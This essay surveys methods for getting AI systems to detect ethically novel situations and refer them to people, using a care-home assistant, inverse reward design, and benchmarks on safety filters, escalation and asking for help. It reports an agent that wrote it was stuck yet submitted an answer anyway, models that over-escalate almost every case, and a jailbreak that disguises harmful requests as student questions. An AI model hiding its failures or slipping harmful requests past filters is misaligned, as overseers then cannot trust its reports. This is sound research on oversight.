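For a distance score to work here, the network would have to place the dialect request near other requests for supper, and the daughter's message far from ordinary reminders about tablets. The first is realistic, since learning to translate tends to make a network place sentences with the same meaning close together. The second would require training that led the network to separate helping someone take tablets from deceiving her into taking them. If no past request involved deception, training did no more to make the network represent deception than it did to make the CoinRun agent represent the coin.

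Energy depends on the logits. Suppose the assistant chooses from a fixed list of actions, and only two logits matter in each case.

| Case | Two largest logits | Softmax confidence | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: late supper, in dialect | 3, 0 | 0.95 | −3.0 |
| B: dead husband's voice, plain words | 8, 0 | 0.9997 | −8.0 |
| C: dead husband's voice, in dialect | 3, 0 | 0.95 | −3.0 |
| D: refusal of treatment | 8, 8 | 0.50 | −8.7 |

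With an energy threshold of −5, the system refers A and C. With a rule that refers requests with a confidence below 0.9, it refers only D. Using both rules, it would send staff every case except the daughter's message. The energy rule would refer that message only if proposing an unapproved means of persuasion lowered the logit for helping with tablets.

### Conflict without novelty, and novelty without conflict

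Case D shows that a detector can succeed on hard moral questions without recognising new ones. A detector based on softmax confidence refers D because two known options receive similar scores, much as a classifier has low confidence on a photograph with two correct labels. Such a detector could perfectly separate well-known dilemmas from routine requests in a test and still fail to refer B.

A question can also be new but involve hardly any conflict. Suppose a son asks the assistant to send him transcripts of what his father says in his sleep. No instruction covers this and nobody has asked before, but every member of staff who hears about it says no. A detector that responds to conflict would miss this case.

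A fair test therefore needs both kinds of case. The detector should score the son's request, but not D, higher than routine requests. If it also scores D higher, it is at least partly measuring moral ambiguity.

The difference also affects what staff do with a referral. Each refusal of treatment needs a judgement about that particular resident, however many refusals the home has handled. The daughter's message calls for a policy on whether the assistant may imitate the dead, and once the manager has decided on one and added it to the assistant's instructions, the next such request is no longer new.

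### When concepts come apart

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on AI safety at Oxford and at the company Aligned AI, explains such questions through model splintering, in which the concepts behind a goal break down as someone's picture of the world changes. He describes this in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new picture.

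His example is an AI that learns from images of people. The smiling ones have "happy" written on them and the others have "sad", and the AI earns reward for the happy images. Then it gains the ability to change the writing. It can now produce a frowning face labelled "happy", and its training doesn't determine whether that should count. In symbols, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ agree on every training case but differ on some new case x:

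R₁(x) ≠ R₂(x).

The daughter's message splits a concept in the same way. Until now, whenever a resident heard her husband's voice, her husband was speaking, so the home's rules on passing messages between relatives did not need to specify whether the voice or the speaker mattered.

In both examples the question comes from a new ability, so it can arise without any change in the inputs. An assistant that could only type might have received the daughter's message and replied that it couldn't do voices. If a software update adds voices, the same message raises a question that the home hasn't settled, even though the distribution of messages hasn't changed. A score fitted to those messages gives the same result before and after the update.

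Armstrong's longest example is an AI chief executive whose task is to raise a company's share price. It has the company make half-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, as assistants and companions. The shareholders receive prototypes at their annual meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. As the AI had planned from the start, this leaves the shareholders with the only such bears in existence, which are good company and bring them status.

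He finds two splits in the story. The first is that the AI gave its shareholders something of value while the share price went to zero, so the share price no longer tracked value to shareholders. That is unexpected but not a moral surprise, because people can try to work out what the bears are worth to their owners and compare it with the loss. The second is over whether anyone should make the bears at all. He expects most people to want more information and more time to think, and calls situations like this morally underdefined.

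The example is less useful as evidence about detection. Bears made from brain tissue would look very unusual to almost any novelty score trained on business decisions, so a system using such a score might well refer the plan to a human, but it might also refer every other new product. His example from American history better illustrates a question with familiar parts. When southern states tried to secede, it wasn't clear from the constitution whether a president could stop them. One president held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it, and his successor, Lincoln, claimed war powers to do so.

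Armstrong also distinguishes values that people hold but haven't stated from values they haven't formed. Asking people reveals the first kind. If they haven't formed a value, their answer may depend on which analogy they think of first or how they encounter the question.

### How people notice

In posts from 2026, Armstrong tries to describe how people cope with such cases. In his account, they first recognise that a situation doesn't fit their usual concepts, then work out which concepts do apply, and finally weigh those to reach a verdict. He compares this to research by Gary Klein and others on how people make sense of unfamiliar situations. He thinks the first two steps are largely unconscious, which would explain why nobody has managed to program them.

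Armstrong illustrates the second step with the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. He gave Claude Fable 5, a language model, a version in which someone grabs "one of his fellows", who is small, pale and a bit stupid, by the neck. The model produced an argument that the creature was human. Its output mentioned the resemblance to the Diogenes story but not the possibility that the creature was a chicken. This was a single prompt, and the word "fellows" would mislead many people too, but it shows how much depends on the description. Someone could truthfully describe the daughter's message as a request to help a resident take her medicine, and a detector that received only that description would have nothing unusual to detect.

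*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes a research programme whose first component is to recognise when an AI is off-distribution "in a value-relevant way". An AI meets unfamiliar inputs all the time, but few of them raise a question of value. Armstrong reports some early successes, such as an algorithm that learned to tell tanks from darkness although the tank photographs in its training data were taken on a cloudy day. This example tests whether a program can separate two features, but not whether it can detect that a question of value has arisen. Armstrong has yet to establish benchmarks for each step of the programme.

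Armstrong also argues that values are harder to extend than factual concepts. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and drop the idea of a vital force because observation showed which concepts were useful. An AI told to avoid human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering when it stops fitting, and observation can't settle what should replace it. A program can often notice that a factual model has splintered because the model makes wrong predictions, but a value can splinter without producing any.

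### A drone ship and a missing sailor

Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, study what an autonomous system needs to know when its orders, rules and duties collide in a way nobody anticipated. They outline a process in five steps:

1. Recognise that the conflict is novel.
2. Assess what type of conflict it is.
3. Work out what information about the situation might be relevant.
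4. Propose courses of action, evaluate them and choose one.
5. Carry it out and check whether the conflict is resolved.

They compare the first step to OOD detection and note that it has to happen before the system acts on its existing policy. Their paper focuses on the knowledge needed for the other steps, and they didn't build or test a detector.

In their main scenario, an uncrewed ship has urgent orders to return to base. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it receives word that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port. Jones and colleagues simulated 1,000 such trips with policies that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of getting home. A well-tuned policy seemed to balance the two sensibly, but it sometimes sent the ship home after it had already detected the sailor.

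Leaving a sailor who has been found violates a norm, because people treat rescue as a duty once they have found the person. Jones and colleagues therefore add a policy that may give up the search while the sailor is still missing but never leaves a sailor it has seen. It performed nearly as well on both goals. They used the literature and their own analysis to infer what people would expect, and didn't survey anyone.

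The fuel limit suggests that a score measuring how far the ship's inputs are from familiar ones could not perform the first step. If we ignore the fuel needed for the search and rescue, the ship can reach a sailor 9.9 miles back and still get home, but a sailor 10.1 miles back creates a conflict because the ship cannot do both. The distances differ by only 0.2 miles, and both are within the range the designers expected. The ship's duty also changes when a camera picks out a head in the water, though the head may alter only a few pixels.

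A program could still calculate from the same inputs that no course of action satisfies every constraint, but it would need a model of the constraints and of what each action leads to. The calculation also detects conflict rather than novelty, so it would give the same result even if the ship had faced this fuel shortage in a hundred training exercises.

To tell whether the conflict is new, the program would have to describe it, for instance as "urgent order against duty of rescue, too little fuel for both", and compare the description with the conflicts it already has answers to. That comparison resembles OOD detection, but the program can make it only after doing some of the work that the outline leaves for the second step. Jones and colleagues themselves object that an earlier system, which handled ethical dilemmas by retrieving similar past cases, may miss subtle differences in context,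 and the same objection applies to a distance score.

Other conflicts would be easier to detect. In a second scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the drone ship can reach only one. Ranking its duties doesn't help, because helping any of the four falls under the same duty. A density score trained on single attacks would flag four simultaneous ones as unusual, so an input score might correctly trigger a referral here.

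By the definitions used for the care home, the sailor's case is novel for the ship if its orders and training don't settle it. It is hardly novel for sailors, who already have a norm for it that nobody gave the ship. A person on shore could answer at once, so referral would work well here if something triggered it.

### Measuring distance in moral features

These objections mostly concern the score's inputs. If the features recorded what matters morally, the score could measure ethical novelty as a distance, just as it measures other kinds of novelty. Suppose the builder of the care home's system describes each request by three yes-or-no features. Past requests include routine ones (0, 0, 0), refusals of treatment (0, 0, 1), and a grandson's request to have a story read in a living footballer's voice (1, 0, 0).

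| Case | Imitates a real person | That person has died | Aims to affect a treatment decision | Distance to nearest past request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Using an ordinary nearest-neighbour score with a threshold of 1, the system makes the right choice in all four cases. The reply is therefore sound within its limits, because the mathematics of distance allows a score to measure ethical novelty.

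The difficulty is choosing the columns. If the builder leaves out the first two, B becomes (1), the same as D, and its distance drops to 0. This holds for every score, however sophisticated. If a representation r assigns the new request x the same features as some familiar request x′, then

S(r(x)) = S(r(x′)).

A builder who includes the feature "imitates a real person who has died" already knows that it might matter and could have written an instruction about it. The score would be most useful for features that nobody has thought of yet, which a hand-made list leaves out.

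A large language model's features don't come from such a list. It was trained on a great deal of writing about grief, deception and consent, so its features may well distinguish the daughter's message from a routine reminder even if nobody at the care home marked the difference. This is the strongest support for the reply. But such a model also represents dialect, politeness, length and thousands of other properties. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, about 1,000 irrelevant features gave the squared distance a standard deviation of 45. A morally important feature five standard deviations from its usual value adds only 25, which is less than that ordinary variation, so someone still has to decide which features should count.

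Armstrong gave a partial answer in an AXRP interview, using the example of images that each show two handwritten digits, one above the other. In training, both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would distinguish the two kinds of image equally well. Unlabelled new data can help narrow down which features matter. Many images of a zero above a one would suggest that the important split is between top and bottom, while a different split matters if the left and right halves of digits vary separately.

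So data can show which features no longer occur together, without anyone listing them in advance. But this works best with many examples, and the daughter's message may be the first of its kind. The data also don't show which of these separations matter to people. In the care home, someone speaking in dialect may ask for supper without using the word "supper", and that difference has no moral significance.

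Sometimes the relevant feature has been visible all along. Armstrong cites the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension of a moral concept. Everyone could already tell men from women, but people came to believe that the difference shouldn't decide who votes. A detector trained on the elections of the time would have found nothing unusual, because the inputs stayed the same when people began to question the rule.

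### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Another approach measures uncertainty about the goal instead of the strangeness of the input. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function for grass and dirt, the terrain she expects. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice didn't penalise because she never thought of it. A robot that optimises her reward function as written may drive straight through the lava.

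Their proposal is that the robot should treat her reward function as evidence about what she wants, in the setting she wrote it for. A path ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses, and its reward is the weighted sum wᵀφ(ξ). Alice's true weights are w*, and the ones she writes down, the proxy, are w̃. The method assumes she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

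P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment, and β says how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any weights w are the true ones:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) is the sum (or integral) of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Without it, the inference would favour weights that give a high reward to everything.

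Suppose Alice can write one of two proxies. One makes the robot avoid grass, and the other makes it cross two cells of grass on a path of the same length. The true weight on grass is −1 or 0, with equal prior probability, and β is 1. Alice would write the first proxy with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88, if the true weight is −1, and with probability 0.5 if it is 0. If she writes it, the robot should raise its probability that the weight is −1 from 50% to 64%.

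No path in training crosses lava, so the lava count is zero under both proxies and the lava weight has no effect on either probability. If the robot's prior gave equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, its posterior does too, assuming the prior treats the weights as independent. As noted earlier, no amount of familiar data removes this kind of uncertainty.

The robot also has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a route across two lava cells saves four points compared with a detour. Depending on the weight given to lava, the route scores 16 points less than the detour, 4 more or 24 more. The average is 4 more, so a robot that maximises its expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample plausible weights and choose the path with the best worst-case score, which is the detour. A referral system could ask Alice whenever the better path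 depends on which plausible weight is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be important but leave them for future work.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

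In the simplest version, the robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In a second version, it has two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A literal robot may head for these cells, while the cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree. This is splintering on a small scale, because each reading is familiar but the combination is new. A density score that modelled the sensors jointly could also flag the combination. In both versions, the robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than the literal ones.

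The more realistic versions have no indicator for lava. The robot receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the terrain. In one version, Alice collects 1,000 examples of familiar terrain and fits a linear reward to these numbers, aiming for +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The averages for the three familiar terrains span at most three of the 50 dimensions, so many different sets of weights give each familiar terrain the same average reward but give lava different ones. The cautious robot avoided lava about as well as it had with an indicator.

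In the other version, Alice trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attaches her reward to the labels. The classifier has to give each lava cell one of these three labels, and there is a fair chance that it will label at least one lava cell as a target. Every method did much worse in this version. The inference still used linear rewards, which couldn't easily reproduce behaviour that depended on a classifier's labels.

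Rewards also have no natural zero, so the worst case for a path depends on what counts as neutral. In preliminary tests, the method worked best when the neutral point was the average of the features seen in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, and they don't claim that the same choice would suit other problems.

### What the method assumes about possible rewards

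The robot avoided lava that nobody had labelled, which is more than a hand-made list of moral features could achieve. But the 50 numbers did distinguish lava from other terrain, and some of the candidate rewards penalised it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. If the robot saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of those amounts probably couldn't express what Alice wants, so all the candidate rewards would be wrong.

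The same limit applies in the care home. If the possible rewards include a term for deceiving residents, the method can refer the daughter's message for the right reason. Suppose that doing what someone asks is worth +1, and that the training data contain no deception, so the weight on deception could be 0 or −3. Granting her request is then worth +1 under one plausible reward and −2 under another, so the assistant should ask. If no term separates her request from an ordinary reminder, granting it is worth +1 under every plausible reward, and the assistant goes ahead.

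However, the dialect is also absent from training, so the method treats it like deception. If the dialect's weight could also be 0 or −3, the late supper is worth between −2 and +1 and goes to staff as well. To let A through, someone has to tell the assistant that dialect has no moral weight, for example by setting its weight to zero in the prior. The method therefore needs the same judgement about relevance as a distance score, but in the prior instead of the features. Lavaland didn't test this, because its only new terrain was one the robot should avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot would also avoid something good, such as a giant pot of gold.

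A builder can still make mistakes less harmful by first treating every unseen feature as possibly important, then crossing features off as staff answer questions. Forgetting to cross off dialect leads to a few needless referrals, whereas a system that relies on a hand-made list will miss the daughter's message if the builder forgot to include deception. This approach helps only with features that the representation contains.

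If staff have handled refusals consistently, the rewards that fit their decisions will agree and case D won't trigger a referral. If staff have disagreed, the inferred reward may remain uncertain and D may be referred too. The spread of plausible rewards doesn't show whether nobody has considered a question or people have considered it and disagree.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a robot works through batches of grid worlds, and in each world a simulated human says which of several candidate reward functions leads to the best behaviour. The robot updates its probabilities after every answer and carries them into the next batch. In one experiment, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier batches. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach the best possible performance, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present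 from the start.

This shows that a robot can learn the value of new features from a modest number of answers. It doesn't test whether the robot can identify when to ask, because Liampas fixed the number of questions per batch in advance. The "new" features had also been in the robot's feature list from the start, with their values held at zero, although it hadn't encountered them before. While the robot was still uncertain, its caution often kept it near its starting point, where the rewards were low but predictable.

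The simulated human knew the true reward function, and inverse reward design assumes that one exists. Alice does want the robot to stay off lava, even though she forgot to say so. The care home may have no such unstated preference about imitating a dead husband. Armstrong told AXRP that he doesn't believe there is a true essence of human value to find, only pieces of values that people have formed in particular settings. If that is true of the daughter's message, the manager is setting the home's policy when she replies, rather than revealing weights that already existed. A different manager, or the same one after hearing from the mother first, might decide otherwise.

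## Tests of language models on moral questions and on stopping to ask

Training on a wide range of text may help a large language model represent moral features that nobody listed, but it also makes it hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

### What counts as familiar to a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text from much of the internet, then train it on example instructions and on answers that people preferred. A company that deploys the model adds its own instructions.

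A request can be familiar at one stage and new at another, so whether it is out-of-distribution depends on which data someone compares it with. In case B, the daughter requests her dead father's voice. Novels and online forums probably contain many families who deceive an elderly relative, so the first stage may have covered the theme. The care home's records contain nothing like her request, and the preference data may not either.

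Developers often keep their training data secret, so builders can't measure how far a request is from it. They can instead measure its distance from their own reference set, such as past requests to the home. Each row of this table assumes the access listed in the rows above it.

| What the builder can get | Scores this makes possible |
| --- | --- |
| Answers as text | Disagreement between repeated answers; distance from a chosen reference set, using another model's features |
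| Logits | Softmax confidence and energy |
| The model's own features | Distance from a chosen reference set, using those features |
| The training data | Distance from the training data itself |

### Energy in a reward model

A reward model rates how well a response to a prompt matches what people prefer. Developers use the ratings to train chatbots and can also use them to check a chatbot's answers after deployment. If the ratings become unreliable on unfamiliar text, developers could use a novelty score to warn someone.

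LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted the energy score because it needs only the model's output. They treat two candidate responses as if they were the two categories of a classifier. With L for the rating, the score is

S(p, r₀, r₁) = −log(exp L(p, r₀) + exp L(p, r₁)).

As with a classifier, two pairs can get different scores even when the model is equally confident in its preference for each. For example, ratings of 3 and 1 score about −3.1, and ratings of −2 and −4 score about 1.9.

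LeVine and colleagues tested an English-language reward model on pairs of summaries. They created unfamiliar inputs by machine-translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred.

| Translated part | Accuracy | AUROC of energy | FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3% | – | – |
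| Prompt | 70.3% | 0.631 | 71.5% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 0.728 | 71.5% |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.771 | 60.2% |

These results are poor, since a simple language identifier would separate English from French almost perfectly. Translation was also a weak reason for referral, since the model made about 277 mistakes per 1,000 comparisons on the English originals and 297 when only the prompt was in another language.

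Ratings may also be low because both responses are bad, so a familiar question with two poor answers would score as novel. As with a classifier's logits, training usually determines the difference between the ratings but not their overall level. That may be one reason energy worked less well with translated prompts than with translated responses.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses. With slight changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too and matched accuracy well. They don't claim that random edits resemble any real change in inputs.

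Neither experiment changed what people value. A translated prompt is like case A, the late supper requested in dialect, because only the wording is new.

### Typical text as a safety filter

Another approach treats harmful text itself as a departure from what is normal. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that attackers will always find prompts that nobody has catalogued, so a filter should learn what acceptable prompts look like and flag the rest. Their system, T3, uses about 40,000 acceptable prompts from three public collections of instructions and no harmful ones. It works as follows:

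1. Three text encoders, which are networks that turn text into features, each produce a vector of length 1 for the prompt.
2. For each encoder, the program computes four numbers that compare the prompt's surroundings with the acceptable prompts. One of them records whether the prompt is closer to some acceptable prompt than that prompt's own k-th nearest neighbour is.
3. A simple model, fitted to the resulting 12 numbers for acceptable prompts, gives unusual combinations a high score.

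Two of the four numbers depend on how close the prompt is to other prompts in the test, so a prompt's score can change with the rest of the test set. A test set full of similar attacks may therefore not show how the filter would treat one attack among ordinary requests.

Ganguly and colleagues use FPR@95 in the same reversed sense as *OpenOOD v1.5*. It is the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones. The results below are for the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the familiar data.

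| Test set | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive posts (OffensEval) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| Harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The filter, T3, was very good at recognising abusive posts but much less reliable on requests for harmful help. Ganguly and colleagues claim that T3 reduced false alarms on OffensEval 37-fold over the best baseline, but the baseline they used flagged 75.2% of safe prompts. Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, flagged 51.7% in the same table, so the reduction over Perspective was about 26-fold. On another set of hateful posts, T3's advantage over Perspective was only threefold, and on Civil Comments Perspective had fewer false alarms than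 T3.

#### Harm or strangeness

High scores on these tests don't establish that T3 detects harm. The safe prompts came from the held-out part of the instruction collections, while the harmful texts came from other datasets, including many social media posts, so a detector could score well by distinguishing instructions from posts.

The tests in other languages have the same weakness. T3 used only English text as its reference and still had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. But as Ganguly and colleagues describe the tests, the safe examples came from the same English reference collections. A filter that flagged everything in German would also do well on toxic German prompts, so the result doesn't show whether T3 would flag a harmless German request.

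When the reference set contained only mathematics, nearly every method could pick out texts about cooking or philosophy. That is useful for keeping a maths tutor on topic, but off-topic texts such as recipes can be harmless.

Ganguly and colleagues also tried a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two replies. They treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Both kinds came from the same source and often differed by only a few words, and no method scored much above an AUROC of 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because even the chosen replies contain a lot of profanity. The labels are also a rough guide to harm, since people can reject a harmless reply for being less helpful. Even so, one would expect this result from a score that responds to unusual text.

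The best evidence that T3 detects harm comes from HILL, an attack that rewrites a harmful request as an innocent question from a student. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and flagged 4.4% of safe prompts. But the rewritten questions share a style, and T3 may be detecting that style instead of harm. Ruling this out would require showing that T3 lets through harmless questions written in the same style.

On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look risky, the two versions of T3 had false-alarm rates of 22% and 25%, compared with 15% for LlamaGuard 3, a model built to classify unsafe text. Ganguly and colleagues then had a language model write a short safety analysis of each prompt and gave the encoders both the prompt and the analysis. This is one way to put morally relevant information into the features, but it raised T3's false-alarm rates to 33% and 41%. The researchers think the explicit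 safety labels made borderline prompts look more like harmful ones.

### Uncertainty about moral dilemmas

A builder who can't get a model's logits can ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used this method for MoralChoice, a survey of 28 language models. The survey has 687 low-ambiguity choices between two actions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

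Scherrer and colleagues put every scenario to the models in six forms, combining three styles of question with both orders of the actions, and sampled five or ten answers to each form. The uncertainty in the combined answers splits into two parts, as it did for a model's parameters, with question forms replacing parameter settings. One part is the average uncertainty when the wording stays the same, and the other is how much the answers depend on the wording. The total is 0 when a model always picks the same action and 1 bit when it picks each half the time. A model that splits evenly on every form has a total of 1 bit, all from the first part. A model that always picks one action on three forms and the other action on the remaining three also has a total of 1 bit, but all of it comes from the wording. A referral rule based only on the total would treat these two models alike.

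Most models chose the commonsense action in low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in high-ambiguity ones, the pattern a referral rule requires. Several of the most capable models of the time were exceptions. GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and five others had an average entropy of about 0.7 in the ambiguous scenarios, roughly an 80–20 split. A rule that referred only near-even splits would have left many of these dilemmas to the model.

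Comparing models wouldn't have helped much either, because agreement among them is poor evidence that a question is settled. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 gave strongly correlated answers to the ambiguous scenarios, with coefficients of at least 0.75. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models firm leanings that carried over to hard cases.

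The survey by Scherrer and colleagues doesn't measure whether a model would refer a dilemma to someone. When models behind an API declined to answer, they added an instruction not to decline, and they left invalid answers out of the calculation. The scenarios come from ten rules of common morality, such as not killing and not deceiving. They test moral ambiguity, as in case D, the refusal of treatment.

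### Irrelevant text before a moral question

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the same scenarios with short stories added to the prompts. The 30 stories were split equally between positive, neutral and negative, and covered matters such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B.

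The measure was the probability that a model would choose an action that follows a moral rule over one that breaks it. In low-ambiguity scenarios, negative stories lowered this probability by an average of more than 30 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B. Neutral and positive stories also lowered it for this model, so part of the drop came from having any story at all. Across the models, the largest drop from a neutral story to a negative one was a little over 10 percentage points.

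GPT-4.1 was steadier, and negative stories had no significant effect on it in high-ambiguity scenarios compared with no story. Its verdicts on 500 everyday situations and 250 online accounts of personal conflicts didn't change significantly either. Images had much less effect than text on the two models that accept image input.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it increased the effect in two of the small models. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect in low-ambiguity scenarios but didn't remove it. In one case, Qwen3's reasoning used an unpleasant story about a roommate as evidence of the user's mood, and so of what the user would probably do. Shaw and colleagues admit that whether context is morally irrelevant is a matter of judgement.

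These shifts matter if the system uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to refer a case. Suppose it refers a case when the probability of the preferred action is below 0.8, and a story about a bad smell lowers the probability of the rule-following action by 0.3. If that probability was 0.95, it falls to 0.65, and the system refers a routine case to staff. If it was 0.45, it falls to 0.15. The rule-breaking action then has a probability of 0.85, so the system takes that action in a case it would otherwise have referred.

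### Asking the model whether to escalate

A builder can also skip the score and ask the model whether to go ahead. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had eight models make a prediction and then choose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The four main tasks were to predict hotel cancellations, loan approvals, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would rate higher.

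They used a simple version of the expected-error rule in which the person is always right. If a wrong action costs R times as much as escalating, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below

τ = 1 − 1/R.

At R = 4, the threshold is 75%. To find each model's own threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, then found the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. The lowest thresholds were 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, and the estimate for Llama 3.3 70B was above 100% because it escalated most cases regardless of the rule's accuracy. Size and model family didn't predict the threshold.

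The models also judged their own accuracy badly and were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Swapping one model for another could therefore drastically change the number of referrals, even if the instructions stayed the same.

At R = 4, stating the costs and letting the model reason first raised the share of correct decisions to act or escalate from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini. Further training on worked examples brought Qwen3.5-9B to nearly 100%, including on a task it hadn't trained on. But the prompt stated the accuracy, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that figure, the model, which hadn't learned to estimate error itself, made one up, and its decisions at R = 4 were correct only 48% to 68% of the time.

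None of the four main tasks requires the model to judge what should happen. Even in the toxicity task, the model predicts other people's labels. A fifth dataset, reported separately, consists of Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a driverless car must spare one of two groups of people. The six models tested on it escalated 68% to 100% of these cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer.

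The models' low accuracy is a simpler explanation for the escalations. They had to predict which group a survey respondent would save, and even with the statistical hint they were right only 61% to 70% of the time. At R = 4, the cost rule would escalate all of these cases, whether or not they involved morality. The dilemma is also very well known, so at most the result shows that models escalate moral ambiguity in a familiar form.

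### Noticing that information is missing

In the escalation test, every case came with a direct question about whether to escalate, but agents at work have to notice for themselves that they need help. In *HIL-BENCH*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. An agent could call a tool to ask for help, but the tool returned the missing information only if the question targeted one of the gaps.

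The table shows how often four models completed a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database: all information given | Database: had to ask | Software: all information given | Software: had to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

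The drop is steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The share of gaps resolved, called recall, is a gentler measure. It ranged from 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex on database tasks to 61% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. The benchmark combines recall R with precision P, the share of questions that targeted a real gap:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps but wastes 92% of its questions scores only 14.5%, so asking about everything leads to a low score. The best score was 57.5%, again for Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks.

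The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude often identified the problem in its written reasoning. In 45% of the cases where it failed to do what the user wanted, it wrote that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Most of the gaps weren't visible in the request. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description and could ask for help but couldn't look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A novelty score computed only on the request would have the same limit, because the reason to ask appears only after the agent has started work.

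Training can improve the questions a model asks. A 32-billion-parameter model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified missing information, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of missing pieces of information it had found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

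Judging by the selection rules, none of the 1,131 gaps is an open question of value. Each must have a single, unambiguous answer stored in the tool, so a request like the daughter's wouldn't qualify. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

### Stopping before the damage is done

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't carry out a task. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as managing files, booking travel and transferring money. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other changes one detail of the request, the environment or the tools, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and deciding at random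 whether to act scores at most 25%.

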